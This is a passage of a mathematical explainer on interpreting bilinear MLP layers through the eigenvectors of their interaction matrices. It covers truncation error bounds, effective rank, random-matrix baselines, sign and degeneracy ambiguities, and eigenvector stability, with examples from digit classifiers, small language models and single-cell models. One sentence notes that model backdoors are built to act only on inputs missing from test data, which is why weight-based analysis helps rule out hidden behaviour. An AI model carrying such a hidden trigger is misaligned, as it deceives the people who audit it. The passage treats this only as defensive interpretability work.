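Either feature alone contributes almost nothing, because its two terms nearly cancel. Together, the features make the positive term large and the negative term small. Pearce and colleagues found this arrangement when they plotted the input features against the two eigenvectors. To check their labels, they also plotted two directions that did not come from the SAE. One was the difference between the unembedding rows of "bad" and "good", and the other was the layer's input for a text consisting only of "not". Each fell near the matching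 group of features.

The two terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the not-good feature's activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. A straight-line fit to the two terms would account for 44% and 58% of the variation, respectively (the squared correlations). Much of the feature's activation therefore depends on the other 510 eigenvectors and on the SAE's rule for keeping only the largest values. Pearce and colleagues state that they hand-picked this circuit, so it shows that such a structure can exist in a trained language model but not how common it is. They did not test how changing the input along the two eigenvectors affects the model's predictions.

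### Gene programs in single cells

*Bilinear MLPs for Single-Cell Analysis* applies the same reading to gene activity, where each eigenvector is a weighted list of genes. A classifier of developing mouse pancreas cells reached about 90% validation accuracy, but only about 40% for delta cells, a rare type. For beta cells, which produce insulin, the first eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and the dot product with its eigenvector clearly separated them from other cells. A second model predicted which of four drugs a lung cancer cell had received and at what dose. For Nutlin, which stabilizes the protein p53, the genes with the largest positive weights included MDM2 and CDKN1A, both known to respond to p53.

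These results agree with established biology, but the algebra error noted earlier makes it unclear whether they describe the trained models. The write-up interprets three eigenvectors for one drug and suggests that they reflect different doses, but its formula allows only two nonzero eigenvalues per output. Either the code uses another formula or the third eigenvector has no effect on the output.

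The write-up also describes the positive and negative genes of an eigenvector as opposite ends of an axis. For ductal cells, one end has genes for early development and the other has genes for hormone secretion. This is a fair description of the dot product v·x, but squaring v·x removes the distinction between the two ends. Cells equally far out at either end change the ductal score by the same amount and in the same direction.

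## Keeping only the largest eigenvalues

The examples so far give interpretations for at most a handful of the several hundred eigenvectors per output direction. Ignoring the others is safe only if their terms add little to the output. How much they add depends on both the eigenvalues, which come from the weights, and the inputs.

### The closest matrix of a given rank

Number the eigenvalues by absolute size, so that |λ₁| ≥ |λ₂| ≥ … ≥ |λ_d|. Truncation to k terms replaces Q with

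Qₖ = λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + … + λₖvₖvₖᵀ

and discards Δ = Q − Qₖ. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank k or less is closer to Q than Qₖ. This holds for two measures of distance. The Frobenius norm, written ‖Δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Δ, which here equals the square root of λₖ₊₁² + … + λ_d². The spectral norm is the largest factor by which Δ stretches any vector, which here is |λₖ₊₁|. Pearce and colleagues rely on the theorem, without naming it, when they rank eigenvectors by absolute eigenvalue.

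To prove this for the spectral norm, let R be any matrix of rank k or less. The eigenvectors v₁ to vₖ₊₁ span k + 1 dimensions, which exceeds the rank of R, so their span contains a unit vector z with Rz = 0. Since Q stretches every vector in that span by a factor of at least |λₖ₊₁|, the vector (Q − R)z = Qz has length at least |λₖ₊₁|. R is therefore at least as far from Q as the truncated matrix is.

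For the output along u, the spectral norm gives the bound

|xᵀQx − xᵀQₖx| ≤ |λₖ₊₁||x|²

This bound needs no data and holds for every input. Pearce and colleagues suggest that such bounds on the weights an explanation leaves out could eventually support safety guarantees. An input along vₖ₊₁ reaches the bound exactly, so tightening it requires some knowledge of the inputs. In the worked layer with u = (1, 2), keeping only the eigenvalue 3 leaves 1.5(x₁ + x₂)². For x = (2, 1) this gives 13.5 instead of 13, an error of 0.5, while the bound is 5. For x = (1, −1) it gives 0 instead of −2, an error of 2, which equals the bound.

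The theorem is about the number of squares, and k neurons can sometimes approximate the output better than k squares can. The single neuron that reproduces the worked layer's output has the rank-one matrix [[1, 2 − √3], [2 + √3, 1]]. Its Frobenius distance from Q is √6, about 2.45, compared with 1 for the truncated matrix. The neuron still computes the output exactly because its matrix differs from Q only by an antisymmetric part. Among symmetric matrices of rank k or less, however, truncation gives the smallest worst-case output error for inputs of a given length.

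If a layer has fewer than half as many neurons as input dimensions, some eigenvalues must be zero whatever its weights are. Each neuron contributes at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so m neurons allow at most m of each sign. For example, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a layer with 64 neurons and an input of length 226 to add numbers modulo 113, so none of its interaction matrices can have a rank above 128. In the six-layer TinyStories model, there are 2,048 neurons and only 512 input dimensions, so the number of neurons doesn't limit the rank. Any low rank there has to come from training or from the choice of output direction.

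### The smallest error in the output

The Frobenius norm treats positive and negative discarded eigenvalues alike, but in the output their terms can cancel. To see how much this matters, suppose the entries of x are independent standard normal variables, with mean 0 and variance 1. Since the eigenvectors are perpendicular unit vectors, the dot products zᵢ = vᵢ·x are also independent standard normal variables. The error is the sum of λᵢzᵢ² over the discarded terms. Each zᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2, so the error has mean tr Δ, the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, and variance 2‖Δ‖². The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the mean:

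E[(xᵀΔx)²] = 2‖Δ‖² + (tr Δ)²

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues derive a more general formula for the average product of two networks' outputs under Gaussian inputs. It reduces to this one when both networks are the discarded part of a bilinear layer.

The trace term can change which eigenvectors are worth keeping. Suppose the eigenvalues are 3, −1.1, 1 and 1, and we can keep only two terms.

| Kept | Discarded | 2‖Δ‖² | (tr Δ)² | Mean squared error |
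|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −1.1 | 1 and 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 and 1 | −1.1 and 1 | 4.42 | 0.01 | 4.43 |

Keeping the two largest absolute eigenvalues gives almost twice the error, because both discarded terms are positive and the truncated output is therefore too low by 2 on average. Adding the constant tr Δ to the truncated output corrects this offset. The error is then 4, compared with 4.42 for the alternative, so ranking by absolute eigenvalue is again the best rule. If the explanation should consist only of squares, one can instead refit the coefficients of the kept terms. Raising them from 3 and −1.1 to 3.5 and −0.6 lowers the error from 8 to 6.

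A long tail of small eigenvalues with the same sign can make the trace term large. With 500 discarded eigenvalues of 0.01 each, 2‖Δ‖² is only 0.1, but (tr Δ)² is 25, so almost all of the error is a constant shift of 5. This shift doesn't matter when the aim is to find what a feature responds to, because the same inputs still produce the highest output. In a classifier, it can change predictions unless every class's logit shifts by the same amount.

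A related problem arises in transformers that rescale each layer's input to a fixed length. On such inputs, subtracting c from every eigenvalue lowers the output by the constant c|x|². Eigenvalues of 2, 1, 1, …, 1 and 0 therefore describe the same function, up to a constant, as 1, 0, 0, …, 0 and −1. Ranking the first list by absolute value would discard the eigenvalue 0 first, although its eigenvector is as informative as the one for 2. When the input length is fixed, it is better to look for eigenvalues far from the bulk of the spectrum than for eigenvalues far from zero.

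### Inputs that favour some directions

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A convenient model is a Gaussian distribution with the same mean μ and covariance matrix Σ as the data. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, use this distribution to approximate ordinary MLP layers by polynomials, because it assumes as little as possible beyond those two statistics. Under it, the mean squared error of a truncated bilinear layer is

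2 tr(ΔΣΔΣ) + 4μᵀΔΣΔμ + (tr(ΔΣ) + μᵀΔμ)²

The first two terms are the variance of the error, and the last is the square of its mean. Setting Σ to the identity and μ to zero gives the earlier formula. For data with distinct classes, Belrose and Rigg use a mixture with one Gaussian per class. The truncation error is then the average of the formula over the classes, weighted by class frequency, so the best terms to keep may differ between classes.

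A large eigenvalue matters little if the data hardly varies along its eigenvector. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and variance s along v, discarding the term λ(v·x)² gives a mean squared error of 3λ²s². Suppose that in the worked layer x₂ is nearly always close to −x₁, so that the variance is 0.01 along (1, 1)/√2, the eigenvector for 3, and 1 along (1, −1)/√2, the eigenvector for −1. Discarding the eigenvalue −1 then gives an error of 3, while discarding the eigenvalue 3 gives an error of 0.0027.

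In digit classifiers, an eigenvector could plausibly rank highly and still have almost no effect on ordinary images, because the stray edge values in unregularized models fall on pixels that are rarely lit. A 2024 workshop paper by Pearce and colleagues ranks eigenvectors by their average activation, λvᵀ(Σ + μμᵀ)v, which partly corrects for this because it depends on the input distribution. But this ranking treats each term separately, even though correlated inputs make the terms correlated too. For zero-mean Gaussian inputs, with a constant offset allowed, the best k-term approximation comes from keeping the k eigenvalues of Σ^½QΣ^½ with the largest absolute values. The eigenvectors of this matrix generally lead to different directions from those of Q.

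Weighting by the data gives up the main advantage of working from the weights. In the example with nearly opposite inputs, the layer outputs 6 for the very rare input (1, 1), but the data-weighted truncation predicts 0. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues make this objection to data-based comparisons in general, because a backdoor is designed to operate only on inputs that the test data lacks. Analysts should therefore keep different terms depending on whether they want to describe typical behaviour or rule out hidden behaviour.

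### Truncated digit classifiers

The simplest evidence comes from the workshop paper's one-layer MNIST model. Pearce and colleagues kept the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues for each digit and measured accuracy on validation images. Accuracy fell by less than 1% when they kept ten eigenvectors per digit, counting both positive and negative eigenvalues. This truncated model uses 100 squares across all digits, a third of the layer's neuron count. The drop in accuracy shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more eigenvectors.

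The ICLR paper repeats the test for models of several widths, with five training runs each. The first few eigenvectors gave similar accuracy at every width, and the narrower models tended to have lower rank. In an appendix, the paper reports that keeping "only a handful" of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by 0.01%, or one of MNIST's 10,000 test images. It doesn't give the exact number of eigenvectors.

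Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, so truncation could change all ten logits considerably without affecting it. MNIST is also an easy dataset. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that linear models can solve it but cannot solve the house-number dataset SVHN. A few eigenvectors might be enough for MNIST because the task needs little computation, in which case the result would not hold for harder tasks.

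*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025), which puts an activation function back into the gate, plots another set of digit spectra, for the digits 5 to 9. It reports that the first few eigenvalues are consistently much more important than the others. This claim is based on the plots, as the paper gives no effective rank and does not test the model's accuracy after truncation. Such a test would be especially useful here because the eigenvector terms do not add up to the trained layer's output. The bound |λₖ₊₁||x|² therefore does not apply to that output, and a term with a small eigenvalue may still matter to it.

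### Truncated language-model features

In the ICLR paper, Pearce and colleagues tested how well a few eigenvectors predict the activations of SAE features in language models. They used three bilinear transformers: the six-layer TinyStories model and two models, with 162 and 335 million parameters, that they trained on FineWeb, a corpus of web text. In each model, they trained an SAE on the output of a bilinear layer about two thirds of the way through. For each feature, they measured the correlation between the truncated sum of eigenvector terms and the feature's activation, using only inputs on which the feature was active.

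With one eigenvector, the correlation averaged about 0.65 across features, and it rose steadily with more eigenvectors. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. The low correlations mostly belonged to features that are never strongly active. These correlations are high for so few eigenvectors, since each matrix has hundreds. But under a straight-line fit, a correlation of 0.65 corresponds to 42% of the variance and 0.75 to 56%, so much of the variation in many features remains unexplained.

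The result also depends heavily on how long the SAE trains. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on layer 12 of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. They measured the correlations over 100,000 activations, using two eigenvectors per feature and excluding features that were active fewer than ten times.

| Relative training time | Mean correlation | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered |
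|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

The reconstruction error is normalized, and "loss recovered" measures how much of the language model's performance remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's real output. Both metrics improved only slightly while the mean correlation more than tripled. In the SAEs with the least training, the features split into a high-correlation group and a low-correlation group, and this split disappeared with longer training. Pearce and colleagues interpret the change as a hidden transition near convergence.

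The language model's weights were the same in all five cases, and only the SAEs differed. Low rank therefore depends on the output directions as well as on the layer. The first and last SAEs would look nearly the same on standard SAE measures, so an analyst could easily use an undertrained one and conclude that the layer's computations are high-rank. The mean correlation was still rising in the longest run, so its final level is unknown. The paper does not report correlations for random output directions, which would show how much of the effect is specific to learned features.

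### What correlation on active inputs leaves out

Pearce and colleagues measured the correlations only on inputs where the feature is active, because noise dominates the other inputs and lowers the correlations. The SAEs for the TinyStories model have 2,048 features, of which 30 are active at a time, so an average feature is active on about 1.5% of inputs. The truncated sum could wrongly predict a high activation on the other 98.5% without changing the reported correlations.

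The AND-like product x₁x₂, which equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², shows how this can happen. Suppose both features have equal strength a whenever the product is active. The positive term alone then gives a², the same as the full product, so keeping only that term gives a perfect correlation on active inputs. When only one feature is present, the product is zero but the positive term gives a²/4. The negative term matters only on inputs where the product is zero, and the measurement excludes those inputs. The SAE's rule of keeping only the largest values might suppress some of these false activations, but that has to be measured separately.

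Correlation also ignores scale and offset. A truncated sum that is always twice the true value, or too low by a constant because of the trace term, can still have a correlation of 1. A high correlation for each feature also doesn't establish that the model would work if the truncated versions replaced the layer. Small errors in each feature can add up across many features, and later layers may respond to the parts that truncation discards. Replacing the layer's output with the truncated versions and measuring the language model's loss would test this directly, as the digit experiments did by measuring accuracy.

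### How regularization changes the effective rank

In a trained layer, most eigenvalues are small rather than exactly zero, so the ordinary rank is uninformative. Pearce and colleagues use a continuous version instead:

effective rank = (Σᵢ |λᵢ|)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

The effective rank equals r if r eigenvalues have the same absolute value and the rest are zero. For the worked matrix, with eigenvalues 3 and −1, it is 16/10 = 1.6. The measure is sensitive to long tails of small eigenvalues, so it cannot replace looking at the spectrum. For example, a spectrum with one eigenvalue of 1 and 500 of 0.01 has an effective rank of about 34, although the first eigenvalue accounts for 95% of the sum of squares.

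In the digit classifiers, weight decay lowered the effective rank and Gaussian noise in the input raised it. The same measure, applied to the pixels of the leading eigenvectors instead of the eigenvalues, showed that noise strongly affected how many pixels each eigenvector used, whereas weight decay did not. Noise therefore produced more eigenvectors, each more specialized. (The main text of the ICLR paper says that input noise lowers the rank and cites the appendix for support, but the appendix reports the opposite.) Shifting the training images, which spreads one pattern over several eigenvectors, also raised the rank. Cleaner pictures and fewer eigenvectors are therefore separate goals that can conflict.

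*Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) reviews a 2004 result by Srebro and colleagues that gives a good theoretical reason for the effect of weight decay. Suppose a matrix is the product of two factors and training penalizes the sum of the squared entries of both. Among all pairs of factors with the same product, the lowest penalty is twice the product's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. For an interaction matrix, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues, so the penalty on the weights acts like a penalty on Σ|λᵢ|. Shrinking a small eigenvalue then reduces the penalty as much as shrinking a large one by the same amount, which pushes small eigenvalues to zero. A penalty on Σλᵢ² would have almost no effect on eigenvalues that were already small.

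*The Nuclear Route* (2025) finds the same equivalence in quadratic networks, whose neurons each compute a square. In these networks, weight decay favours solutions that a network with fewer neurons could also implement. For a bilinear layer, the argument predicts the direction of the effect but not its exact size, because the layer has a third factor, P, and each neuron contributes to many outputs. The optimizer also matters. According to *Spectral Weight Decay*, weight decay is equivalent to a squared penalty only under plain stochastic gradient descent, and Pearce and colleagues trained with AdamW.

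A similar calculation suggests why noise has the opposite effect. If each entry of the layer's input receives independent Gaussian noise of variance τ², the variance of the output along u is

4τ²|Qx|² + 2τ⁴‖Q‖²

Training discourages this variance because it makes predictions unreliable. The second term is proportional to Σλᵢ², which for a given Σ|λᵢ| is smallest when the eigenvalues all have the same magnitude. Noise therefore favours many moderate eigenvalues over a few large ones. This explanation is incomplete because the first term depends on the data. Also, the digit experiments added noise to the pixels, so the noise passed through the embedding matrix before reaching the bilinear layer.

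### A baseline for large eigenvalues

Even a matrix of noise has a largest eigenvalue, so a leading eigenvector means little unless its eigenvalue is larger than chance would produce. If a large symmetric d × d matrix has independent entries with mean 0 and standard deviation s, its eigenvalues fill the range from −2s√d to 2s√d, with a density shaped like a half-ellipse. Pearce and colleagues use such a matrix as the baseline for the sentiment-negation feature, whose two outlying eigenvalues lie well beyond the baseline's edges at ±0.18.

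Theory gives some support for keeping only the largest eigenvalues. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) analyses quadratic networks that learn a quadratic target from limited and noisy data. The learned matrix behaves like the target matrix plus a random symmetric matrix, after a shrinking step that sets small eigenvalues to zero. Its spectrum has a spike at zero, sometimes a bulk of values near zero, and a few outliers whose eigenvectors align with the target's leading eigenvectors. Under these assumptions, the edge of the bulk is a natural place to truncate.

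The alignment is only approximate, and it is poor for eigenvalues close to the edge. Suppose a matrix consists of one real term θvvᵀ plus noise. By a standard result on large random matrices, the term produces an outlier only if θ exceeds s√d. The outlier's eigenvalue is then θ + s²d/θ, and its eigenvector has a squared cosine similarity of 1 − s²d/θ² with v. With the sentiment-negation baseline's d = 512 and s = 0.004, a real term of strength 0.12 would produce an eigenvalue of 0.19, just outside the noise, but the squared cosine would be only 0.43. For the feature's positive outlier, at 0.62, the squared cosine would be 0.98. It is therefore risky to interpret the eigenvectors of outliers close to the edge, even when the outliers are real.

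Outliers can also account for only a small part of the matrix. If the entries of a 512 by 512 interaction matrix have a standard deviation of 0.004, the squared eigenvalues add up to about 4.2, and a pair of outliers at 0.62 and −0.66 contributes only a fifth of that. On standard Gaussian inputs, the many small eigenvalues would together cause most of the variation in the output. If a truncated version predicts the output much better than this on real text, it is because the text's activations are concentrated along the outlying eigenvectors. This concentration cannot be determined from the weights alone.

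Independent Gaussian entries are a weak baseline for a bilinear layer because they ignore how the layer is built from neurons. If only one neuron contributes to an output direction, and its weight vectors are random, the interaction matrix has two nonzero eigenvalues of roughly equal size and opposite sign. In 512 dimensions, these lie about eight times as far from zero as the edge of the spectrum of a Gaussian random matrix whose entries have the same typical size. A pair of outliers may therefore mean only that one neuron dominates the output direction, whether or not that neuron computes anything interpretable. A fairer baseline would be the spectrum for the same output direction u after shuffling the entries within each row of W and V, which keeps the size of each neuron's weights but destroys their pattern.

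## When the eigenvectors are not unique

The spectral theorem guarantees that an interaction matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, but there may be more than one such set. The sign of every eigenvector is arbitrary. When several eigenvalues are equal, their eigenvectors are not uniquely determined, and when eigenvalues are nearly equal, small changes in the weights can change their eigenvectors greatly. The eigenvectors also depend on the units of the input coordinates.

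### The sign of an eigenvector

The eigenvectors v and −v give the same term λ(v·x)², and which one the software returns depends on how it does the arithmetic. *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning* (2022) reports that NumPy and SciPy, with their default settings, tend to return different signs for the same matrix, although each returns the same signs on every call.

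The choice of sign matters when people look at the vectors. In *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007) repeatedly drew 200 of 265 face photographs at random and computed the first three eigenfaces, which are singular vectors of the set of photographs, displayed as images. Between runs, the second eigenface, and sometimes the third, turned into its photographic negative. The blue and red regions in pictures of digit eigenvectors can swap in the same way.

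A simple convention is to make the largest entry positive. This needs no data, but it is unstable for a vector such as (1, −1)/√2, where a tiny change in the weights decides which entry is larger. Bro and colleagues instead choose the sign that agrees with most of the data, weighted by how strongly each data point aligns with the vector. Adapted to an eigenvector, their rule is to compute

s = Σₓ sign(v·x)(v·x)²

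over a set of inputs and to flip v if s is negative. In a bilinear layer, (v·x)² is the eigenvector's activation divided by λ, so the rule compares the total activation from inputs on the two sides of v. For v = (1, −1)/√2 and the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3), the sum is 0.5 − 0.5 − 4.5 = −4.5, and the rule picks (−1, 1)/√2. Pearce and colleagues follow a similar convention in their workshop paper, choosing the sign for which the blue region resembles the most strongly activating inputs.

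When both sides produce similar total activations, s is close to zero and the sign is arbitrary again. Showing the top inputs from each side is then better than choosing one side. Calculations can avoid the problem by using quantities that contain v twice, such as the matrix vvᵀ or the product (v·d₁)(v·d₂), which gives an eigenvector's contribution to the interaction of two features.

### Signs in a stack of layers

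The arbitrary sign matters when an eigenvector v of a later layer serves as the output direction for the layer before it. Replacing v with −v negates every eigenvalue of the earlier layer's interaction matrix and leaves its eigenvectors the same.

In the two-layer worked example, the second layer's eigenvector (1, −1)/√2 gives the first layer eigenvalues of 1.06 and 0.35. Flipping the eigenvector's sign to (−1, 1)/√2 changes them to −1.06 and −0.35. For x = (2, 1), the dot product of this eigenvector with the first layer's output changes from 4.95 to −4.95, but the second layer squares it, so the network's output stays the same. An analyst who saw only the first layer's eigenvalues would call both of that layer's eigenvectors excitatory before the flip and inhibitory after it.

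The relative signs do carry information. If μⱼ and rⱼ are the first layer's eigenvalues and eigenvectors for this direction, the second layer computes a multiple of

[Σⱼ μⱼ(rⱼ·x)²]² = Σⱼ Σₖ μⱼμₖ(rⱼ·x)²(rₖ·x)²

Flipping the sign of v negates both μⱼ and μₖ, so their product is well defined. Two eigenvectors reinforce each other if their eigenvalues have the same sign and cancel if the signs are opposite.

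This affects how to read the two-layer digit classifier of Pearce and colleagues. The signs of the second layer's eigenvalues are meaningful because the output direction is a digit's unembedding vector. But in the negative branch for the digit 6, the labels "positive" for the sharp lines and "negative" for the vague 6-like shapes could be swapped. With either labeling, an input that matches only one group lowers the score for 6, while an input that matches both equally has little effect through this branch.

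The labels can be made comparable between digits by applying Bro and colleagues' rule, for each digit, to the first layer's outputs on images of that digit. A positive eigenvalue then means that its eigenvector strengthens the branch's usual response to that digit.

### Repeated eigenvalues

For the output direction u = (1, −2), the worked layer computes

(x₁ + x₂)² − 2x₁x₂ = x₁² + x₂²

and its interaction matrix is the identity. Every nonzero vector is an eigenvector of the identity with eigenvalue 1, so any pair of perpendicular unit vectors is a valid answer. For example, x₁² + x₂² also equals ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)². The first form suggests that the layer reads the two inputs separately, while the second suggests that it reads their sum and difference. Nothing in the matrix favours either description.

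The same freedom exists whenever several eigenvalues coincide. As *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) states for graph matrices, any orthogonal basis of the shared eigenspace gives a valid set of eigenvectors. Let the columns of V be one orthonormal basis of a degenerate eigenspace. Any other orthonormal basis has the form VR, where R is a rotation or reflection, and

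(VR)(VR)ᵀ = VRRᵀVᵀ = VVᵀ

The matrix Π = VVᵀ projects a vector onto the eigenspace, keeping the part inside the eigenspace and removing the rest. Π does not depend on the choice of basis, so the group's combined contribution to the output, λ|Πx|², doesn't either. An analyst can therefore report the eigenspace and this total, but not the individual terms, which do depend on the basis.

If a calculation needs specific eigenvectors, a convention can supply them. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) projects the coordinate axes onto the eigenspace in order, keeps the earliest projections that form a basis, and orthonormalizes them. For the plane perpendicular to (1, 1, 1), this gives (2, −1, −1)/√6 and (0, 1, −1)/√2. The result is reproducible, but it depends on the order of the inputs. Projecting known feature directions instead would give more readable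 vectors, but their meaning would come from the chosen features and not from Q.

Exact ties are rare among the nonzero eigenvalues of a trained layer. The eigenvalues of a two-by-two symmetric matrix [[a, b], [b, c]] differ by √((a − c)² + 4b²), so a tie requires both a = c and b = 0, and nothing in training generally makes both hold exactly. Symmetry can produce ties, however. If shifting all the inputs around a ring never changes the output, the eigenvectors are waves, and the sine and cosine of each frequency generally share an eigenvalue. Mixing the two shifts the wave along the ring, so the peak positions in any one eigenvector are arbitrary.

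When a layer has few neurons relative to its inputs, the eigenvalue zero is also repeated. The modular-addition layer of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, with 64 neurons and 226 inputs, has at least 98 zero eigenvalues for every output direction. Software still returns an eigenvector for each one. These eigenvectors can look like features when plotted, but they contribute nothing to the output.

### Nearly equal eigenvalues

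A near-tie does determine the eigenvectors, but a small change in the weights can turn them a long way. Start with a matrix that has 1 + g and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that its eigenvectors are the coordinate axes and their eigenvalues differ by the gap g. Now add a small interaction δ:

[[1 + g, δ], [δ, 1]]

To find the new eigenvectors, subtract (1 + g/2) times the identity, which changes the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors. This leaves [[g/2, δ], [δ, −g/2]]. The vector (cos θ, sin θ) is an eigenvector of this matrix when

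tan 2θ = 2δ/g

so θ is the angle through which the eigenvectors have turned. For g = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, tan 2θ = 1 and the angle is 22.5 degrees. Yet the output has changed by only 2δx₁x₂, which is at most 1% of its original value for any input.

Chandler Davis and William Kahan proved a general limit on such rotations in 1970. Let Q̂ = Q + E be the changed matrix, and number the eigenvalues of both matrices from highest to lowest. In the form given by Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, the angle θ between the two versions of eigenvector j satisfies

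sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / min(|λ̂ⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ|, |λ̂ⱼ₊₁ − λⱼ|)

provided that λⱼ lies strictly between λ̂ⱼ₊₁ and λ̂ⱼ₋₁. Here ‖E‖ is the spectral norm, and the highest and lowest eigenvalues have only one neighbour to consider.

The proof for a single eigenvector is short. Let v be eigenvector j of Q, and let v̂ᵢ be any other eigenvector of Q̂. Then

v̂ᵢ·(Ev) = v̂ᵢ·(Q̂v) − v̂ᵢ·(Qv) = (λ̂ᵢ − λⱼ)(v̂ᵢ·v)

Dividing v̂ᵢ·(Ev) by the difference in eigenvalues gives the component of v along each other eigenvector v̂ᵢ. The squares of these components add up to sin²θ, and the squares of the v̂ᵢ·(Ev) add up to at most ‖E‖², which gives the bound.

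The bound mixes eigenvalues from both matrices, but someone studying a single model knows only one of them. Yu and colleagues therefore prove a version that uses only the original gaps, at the price of a factor of two:

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁)

They also found papers that relied on a one-matrix condition without justifying it. The table shows both bounds for the two-by-two example with δ = 0.01.

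| Gap g | Actual rotation | Davis–Kahan bound | One-matrix bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6° | 0.6° | 1.1° |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 5.7° | 11.5° |
| 0.02 | 22.5° | 24.5° | no limit |
| 0.002 | 42.1° | 64.8° | no limit |

In a large spectrum, outlying eigenvalues have much more stable eigenvectors than the rest. The random baseline for the sentiment-negation feature has 512 eigenvalues between −0.18 and 0.18, about 0.0007 apart on average. Random noise a tenth as large as the matrix entries would typically give neighbouring eigenvectors an interaction of 0.0004, more than half the average gap, and mix them heavily. The same noise has a spectral norm of about 0.018. If all the other eigenvalues stay within the baseline's range, the outlier at 0.62 has a gap of 0.44, and the one-matrix bound limits its eigenvector's rotation to about 5 degrees. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues are therefore poor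 candidates for individual features, even when they look meaningful.

These gaps are differences between signed eigenvalues. The feature's two outliers, 0.62 and −0.66, have almost the same absolute value but are far apart, so a small change to the matrix cannot mix their eigenvectors much. But it can swap their order in a ranking by absolute value, so the first eigenvector in another training run might correspond to the second in this one.

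For a cluster of close eigenvalues, the remedy is the same as for exact ties: treat the cluster as one subspace. According to *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010), Davis and Kahan stated their theorem for subspaces to avoid the difficulties with repeated eigenvalues. The comparison uses principal angles, which generalize the angle between two lines. If V and V̂ hold orthonormal bases of two subspaces, the singular values of V̂ᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles. For a group of m neighbouring eigenvectors, Yu and colleagues show that the square root of the sum of the squared sines is at most

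2√m ‖E‖ / (smaller of the gaps above and below the group)

The bound does not depend on the gaps between eigenvalues inside the group. If the two-by-two example with g = 0.02 is part of a larger matrix whose other eigenvalues are all zero, a change with ‖E‖ = 0.01 can turn the individual eigenvectors by 22.5 degrees, but it tilts the plane they span by at most about 1.6 degrees.

Applying the bounds requires a rough estimate of E's size. When the uncertainty comes from the output direction, as when someone retrains the sparse autoencoder that supplied u, E is the interaction matrix for the change in u, and its norm can be calculated exactly. If the whole model is retrained, the only way to estimate E is to train the model again and compare.

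### Rescaling the inputs

Eigenvectors also depend on the input coordinates. Suppose we write the input as x = Sz, where z holds the new coordinates and S is an invertible matrix. Then

xᵀQx = zᵀ(SᵀQS)z

so the matrix in the new coordinates is SᵀQS. If S is a rotation, the eigenvalues stay the same and the eigenvectors rotate with the coordinates. Stretching the coordinates has a less harmless effect. Take the worked matrix Q = [[1, 2], [2, 1]] and S = diag(1, 2), which amounts to measuring the second input in units twice as large. This gives

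SᵀQS = [[1, 4], [4, 4]]

The eigenvalues change from 3 and −1 to about 6.77 and −1.77. The new eigenvectors are roughly (0.57, 0.82) and (0.82, −0.57). In terms of the original inputs, the output is now

6.77(0.57x₁ + 0.41x₂)² − 1.77(0.82x₁ − 0.28x₂)²

For x = (2, 1), the total is still 13, but the two terms are about 16.3 and −3.3 instead of 13.5 and −0.5. The first eigenvector no longer weights the inputs equally, and the two vectors that multiply x are no longer perpendicular.

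Both matrices have one positive and one negative eigenvalue. By Sylvester's law of inertia, Q and SᵀQS have the same numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues whenever S is invertible. This is because the number of positive eigenvalues equals the largest dimension of a subspace on which the output is positive for every nonzero input, and an invertible change of coordinates preserves the dimension of any subspace. The same argument works for negative eigenvalues.

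The rest of the spectrum generally changes. If we divide each eigenvector of the worked matrix Q by the square root of its absolute eigenvalue and use the results as the columns of S, the new matrix is diag(1, −1). Its effective rank is 2, compared with 1.6 for Q and 1.5 after the stretch by diag(1, 2). Whether one eigenvector dominates an output, or a spectrum has low effective rank, therefore depends on the scale chosen for each input. The number of neurons needed to reproduce the output depends only on the signs of the eigenvalues, so the choice of scale does not affect it.

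We can use the data to set the scale. The data-weighted matrix Σ^½QΣ^½ from the discussion of truncation is SᵀQS with S = Σ^½, which is Q written in coordinates where the inputs have unit variance in every direction. This makes the result independent of the original units but dependent on the dataset.

### Normalization gains and bias coordinates

Transformers rescale coordinates in their normalization layers, which typically divide the input by a measure of its size and then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. If γ is the vector of gains, one can decompose either Q, which acts on the coordinates after the gains, or diag(γ) Q diag(γ), which acts on the coordinates before them. Both describe the layer exactly. With gains of 1 and 2, they are the two matrices just compared, and their eigenvectors differ.

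The version before the gains is usually more convenient for comparing eigenvectors with residual stream features, because the remaining division by size scales every direction equally. This division multiplies the layer's quadratic output by a positive number that varies with the input, but it does not change the eigenvectors.

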